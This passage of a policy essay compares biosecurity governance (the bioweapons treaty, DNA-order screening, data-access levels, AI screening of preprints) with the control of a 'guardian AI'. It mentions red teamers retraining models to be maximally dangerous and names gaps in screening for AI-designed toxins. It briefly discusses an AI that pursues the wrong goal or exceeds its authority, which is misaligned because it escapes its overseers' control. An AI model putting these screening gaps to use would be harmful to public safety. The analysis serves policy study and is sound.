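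Safety testing would need careful treatment as well. In *Analogous Risks and Lessons for AI Model Red Teaming*, Roberts compares gain-of-function research with red teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. He was struck that governments regulate the first heavily and simply encourage the second. The difference makes sense for most red teamers, who look for abilities that a model already has, whereas a gain-of-function experiment can create a new pathogen. But testers sometimes retrain a model to be as dangerous as possible to see how bad it could get, which is much closer to what Fouchier and Kawaoka did. A sensible rule would allow this but require testers to delete the retrained weights afterwards and, until then, guard them at least as well as the original weights.

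The United States has not created such a category. Its 2026 policy applies when somebody plans to make a dangerous computer-designed agent, but it does not cover purely computational research unless a country or institution of concern takes part. A researcher may therefore use federal money to train a model to design more transmissible viruses, and the funding ban applies only when somebody proposes to make such a virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

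## Defensive biology, automated screening and the limits of the comparison

American rules on risky research mostly deal with accidents and careless publication. Governments also study biological weapons to defend against them, and this is biology's closest parallel to a guardian AI. For example, researchers may have to make an engineered strain of anthrax to find out whether a vaccine would stop it.

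### Defence that looks like attack

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has nearly 190 member states. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance with vaccines. The treaty lists no forbidden germs and sets no maximum amounts, so it also covers agents that nobody has invented yet, but whether a flask of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner wants it for.

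The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check compliance. When governments negotiated it, few thought biological weapons were much use in war, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. Members began working on an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without reliably catching cheats. Cheating is hard to detect because weapons work can look the same as legitimate research and a laboratory can clean up quickly before inspectors arrive, as Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts considered restrictions on breweries, because their equipment can also produce weapons.

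A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity. The Security Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have settled the matter. According to Arms Control Today (2024), the accusation was one of several events that led members to discuss verification again.

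The Soviet Union had shown how much a treaty member could hide. After joining the treaty, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after senior scientists began to defect in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, but Russia has never properly declared it over, and Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it existed, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*.

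In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The Defense Department had used ordinary commercial equipment to build a small germ factory in Nevada, which made harmless relatives of anthrax. It also planned to reproduce a vaccine-resistant anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Critics answered that the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective work covers germs but not weapons designed to deliver them. The United States had left the projects out of its annual reports to other members of the treaty, and it would surely have been alarmed to find a secret germ factory and a bomblet in Russia.

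Scale can sometimes help outsiders judge whether biological work is defensive. Soviet factories could make anthrax by the tonne, far more than any vaccine test requires. Small projects can't be judged this way, and NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* warns that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. It cites a case in which Anthropic's safeguards let Claude help a user because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. Weakening a pathogen is a normal step towards a vaccine, but Anthropic thought the work could also contribute to a weapon.

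### Whether such research is worth the danger

Supporters of this research argue that nobody can prepare for a weapon without knowing what it does. A vaccine that works against natural anthrax may fail against an engineered strain. The Nevada project tested whether a terrorist group could buy the parts for a germ factory without anybody noticing, which would be hard to learn from theory alone. Making a small amount of a strain to test a vaccine also adds fairly little to the danger if an enemy already has it.

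But defensive research also gives more people access to dangerous germs. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's main biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in American history came from the programme meant to protect against one. The government responded to the letters by expanding biodefence research, which gave many more people similar access.

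Secret research also frightens rivals. NTI describes this as a "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which then arms itself. It adds that suspicion in one area tends to spread to others, so China might revise its view of American intentions on biological weapons because the United States is seeking superiority in AI.

Copying a known weapon for defensive research is much easier to justify than inventing a new one to see whether it is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an enemy will attack with a particular biological agent, and that research on it would prevent a fifth of the harm. The research is then worth doing only if its own chance of causing an equally bad disaster is below 2%. If an enemy is unlikely to use the agent, and the chance of attack is only 0.1%, the limit falls to 0.02%. A developer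 who trains a guardian AI to break into data centres faces the same choice between abilities that rivals already have and abilities that nobody has yet.

Some defensive work does not involve creating the threat it is meant to counter. According to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, specialists working with the Pentagon are using AI to analyse how billions of possible changes to antibodies might affect their response to new forms of coronavirus. This won't reveal how dangerous a new virus would be, but a leak would release a list of antibodies rather than a virus.

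### Screening orders for DNA

Many biology projects begin with an order for custom DNA or RNA, so the companies that make it can stop some dangerous work before it starts. They check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist considers what the fragment does and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The company then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.

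Many of the large companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily follow a common screening procedure, but somebody with bad intentions can order from a company that doesn't screen. If 80% of companies screened perfectly and the rest did not screen at all, a customer who chose one company at random would have a 20% chance of getting a dangerous sequence. A customer who tried ten would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that didn't screen, unless the companies that refused the order warned the others. A customer can also split a sequence between companies, much as an AI developer can split a training run between cloud providers. In a test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus.

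Comparison with listed sequences can miss threats because AI can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a very different sequence. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that they had generated tens of thousands of such variants on a computer, and that existing screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the toxins, so the share of working designs that would pass screening is unknown.

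Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests using AI models such as Evo 2, which learned from the DNA of many kinds of organism, to estimate what an unfamiliar sequence would do. This could catch dangerous orders that match nothing on any list. But Evo 2's developers deliberately left viruses that infect people out of its training data, so the model is bad at judging them. A model good enough to recognise an unfamiliar human virus as dangerous would probably also help somebody design one. The companies would therefore have to guard their screening model, much as the owners of a guardian AI would have to guard theirs.

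### Restricting the data that models learn from

The omission from Evo 2 was one developer's choice. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose rules that would keep the most hazardous new data from reaching AI developers. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

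| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which includes most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Users with accredited identities |
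| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| 4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Users who pass screening beforehand |

The lead researcher would classify an experiment's data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and handle the most worrying cases, and researchers could appeal. Unlike the grant conditions that govern most American biology, the rules would apply to privately funded laboratories. Officials would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers need it quickly.

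At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to isolated computers that hold the data, and a checker would decide which results could leave. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside. Health researchers already study patients' records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England, but nobody has used the method for very large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for the first such system because small laboratories could not afford one.

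There is some evidence that withholding data works. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers removed viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's colleagues trained it further on human viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. This supports the idea that the data matters, but it also means that anyone with the data and an open-weight model can undo the developer's precaution.

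The proposal covers only new data, and the genomes of many dangerous viruses are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the critical data is functional data, measurements of what particular mutations do, which is expensive to produce. They admit that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone. If those models keep improving, the levels will restrict the wrong data. The rules would also achieve little if another country with good laboratories published the same measurements.

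Deciding before the data exists avoids the problem with the bird flu papers, which reviewers assessed after the work was finished. This approach would be hard to copy for general-purpose AI because harmful training data is harder to separate out. Measurements of viral mutations are a small and recognisable category, but a language model can learn to attack software from the same ordinary code it learns programming from.

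### Searching published papers for dangerous research

AI can also be used to screen research that scientists have already published. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post work before peer review. It describes this as screening 52,000 papers with keywords and language models, but only a small part of the collection went through the language models.

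| Step | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected from bioRxiv | 52,713 |
| Mentioned a listed agent, technique or policy term | 2,361 (4.5%) |
| Most recent of these, scored by the model GPT-4.1 | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 (23.2% of those scored) |

GPT-4.1 read each title and abstract three times and gave scores from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work made a pathogen more harmful. The system flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3. It flagged 11.4% of the papers under criteria for dual-use research of concern, 14.2% under criteria for pathogens with pandemic potential, and 5.3% for practical details such as how to produce an agent. Some papers were in more than one group. If it flagged the other 1,361 papers with keywords at the same rate, it would flag about 550 papers altogether, or 1% of the collection.

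To check the method, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random bioRxiv papers without any of the keywords and 500 random papers from a site that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing. The bioRxiv papers averaged 0.020 and the others 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the papers with keywords. So the system can distinguish virology from unrelated subjects, but a reviewer needs to distinguish dangerous virology from harmless virology, which is much harder.

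The other checks were less encouraging. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the papers with keywords an average score of only 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. Agreement between GPT-4.1's own three readings ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Only 8 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest on ways to obtain or synthesise an agent and details useful for making a weapon, where a mistake could matter most. No large group of human experts checked the flags, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers deserve concern.

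Flagging a paper that meets any of 17 criteria also makes false alarms more likely. If each criterion had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless paper, about 16% of harmless papers would be flagged. The real criteria overlap, which would lower this figure. The same problem produces many false alarms in the search for secret training runs.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors did anything wrong. They suggest using such a system to choose which proposals experts should read first, which seems reasonable if the experts also read a random sample of the rest. The system could also help AI developers decide which papers to leave out of training data. The team is publishing its annotated dataset so that others can check the results, but if the scores are accurate, the dataset also shows which papers would be most useful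 to someone planning an attack.

### An AI system to verify the treaty

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would get other countries to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and would develop an "AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the purpose. This was surprising because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged other members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening.

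The government gave few details. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, it published no plan and submitted no working paper to the treaty meetings that December, but held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed questions beginning with "What exactly is AI?" The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, said AI could help members fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and improve DNA screening. He said AI might eventually support verification, but did not connect the two when he returned to verification at the end of his speech.

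Georgetown Security Studies Review describes a modest version in which the AI would read treaty members' annual reports in every language and compare them with budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. It might notice that a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing, or had bought equipment for handling very infectious germs. A human analyst would review each lead, and members could then ask the country concerned for an explanation. The AI would not decide whether anyone had broken the treaty. The Review recommends a voluntary one-year trial to see whether this produces better reports and useful questions.

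The system would have few public reports to read. In the year covered by the treaty office's 2025 report, 113 members submitted annual reports but 74 restricted theirs, leaving 39 public reports from about a fifth of the membership. An AI that used only public information would scrutinise the most open countries most closely and might overlook a country that published nothing. A government could also plant false information for it to find. The reports would also omit the cases that matter most, since the Soviet Union did not declare its weapons programme and the United States did not declare its three defensive projects.

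By August 2026 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group were still trying to agree on a report about strengthening the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says that 93.5% of the draft had formal or informal agreement, but none of it binds members unless they agree on the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding. The daily accounts of the session record no American proposal for an AI system. The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if members adopt the draft, it would only set up another working group to discuss verification.

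### Where biology stops being a good guide

A pathogen does not pursue goals. Viruses can evolve to escape a vaccine, but a virus in a sealed laboratory doesn't look for careless staff or change its behavior during an inspection. Engineers can therefore test an air filter and expect it to work the same way the next day. A vaccine may have side effects, but it can't stop its makers from withdrawing it. Experience from biology is useful for two of the four ways a guardian AI could cause a catastrophe, theft and misuse by the people in charge, but almost irrelevant to a system that pursues the wrong goal or exceeds its authority.

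The obstacles to misuse also differ. Anyone can copy a viral genome from a database, but turning it into a virus takes materials, equipment and practice. According to UNN, experts still see a significant barrier between digital tools and real biology. A stolen AI model is ready to use as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. However, a pathogen copies itself once it is loose, so the obstacles in biology help defenders mainly before release. A DNA order also contains the design of what the customer wants to make, so the seller can compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Chip sellers can check who their customers are, but an order for chips doesn't show what model will run on them, so somebody has to keep watching how customers use them.

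CBW Events gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Lewis thinks they are easy to produce but poor weapons, because they are unpredictable and could easily infect the attacker. Both explanations are probably partly right, but only the treaty's contribution offers much hope for AI. Governments gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, and drug companies gave up nothing, whereas the AI models that can break into computers are the same ones that businesses pay for. An agreement to limit AI would therefore need much stronger enforcement than the Convention has ever had.

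Defence is hard to tell from attack in both biology and AI because outsiders don't know what people intend, but the problem is worse for a guardian AI. Rivals could see that a vaccine was harmless, whereas a finished guardian would be able to break into their computers whatever its owners intended. A government that builds one in secret should expect others to treat it as a weapon, as Americans would have treated a germ factory in Russia. The anthrax letters are a reason to have outsiders review such a project before it starts, and to give as few people as possible access to what it makes.

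Biology also suggests what automated screening can do. It can make dangerous work harder and direct experts to the right cases if people check its results and suppliers cannot opt out. It cannot give inspectors a right of entry that governments have refused. An AI that verified an AI treaty would need access to data centres, and making it more intelligent would not provide that access.

Lewis thinks an agreement needs a shared sense of danger and as few participants as possible, but that it would have limited value without China. Under the biological treaty's consensus rule, a couple of governments can hold up nearly 190. Only a few countries can build the most advanced AI or supply the chips for it, so they could begin with a much smaller agreement, although the result would affect every country.
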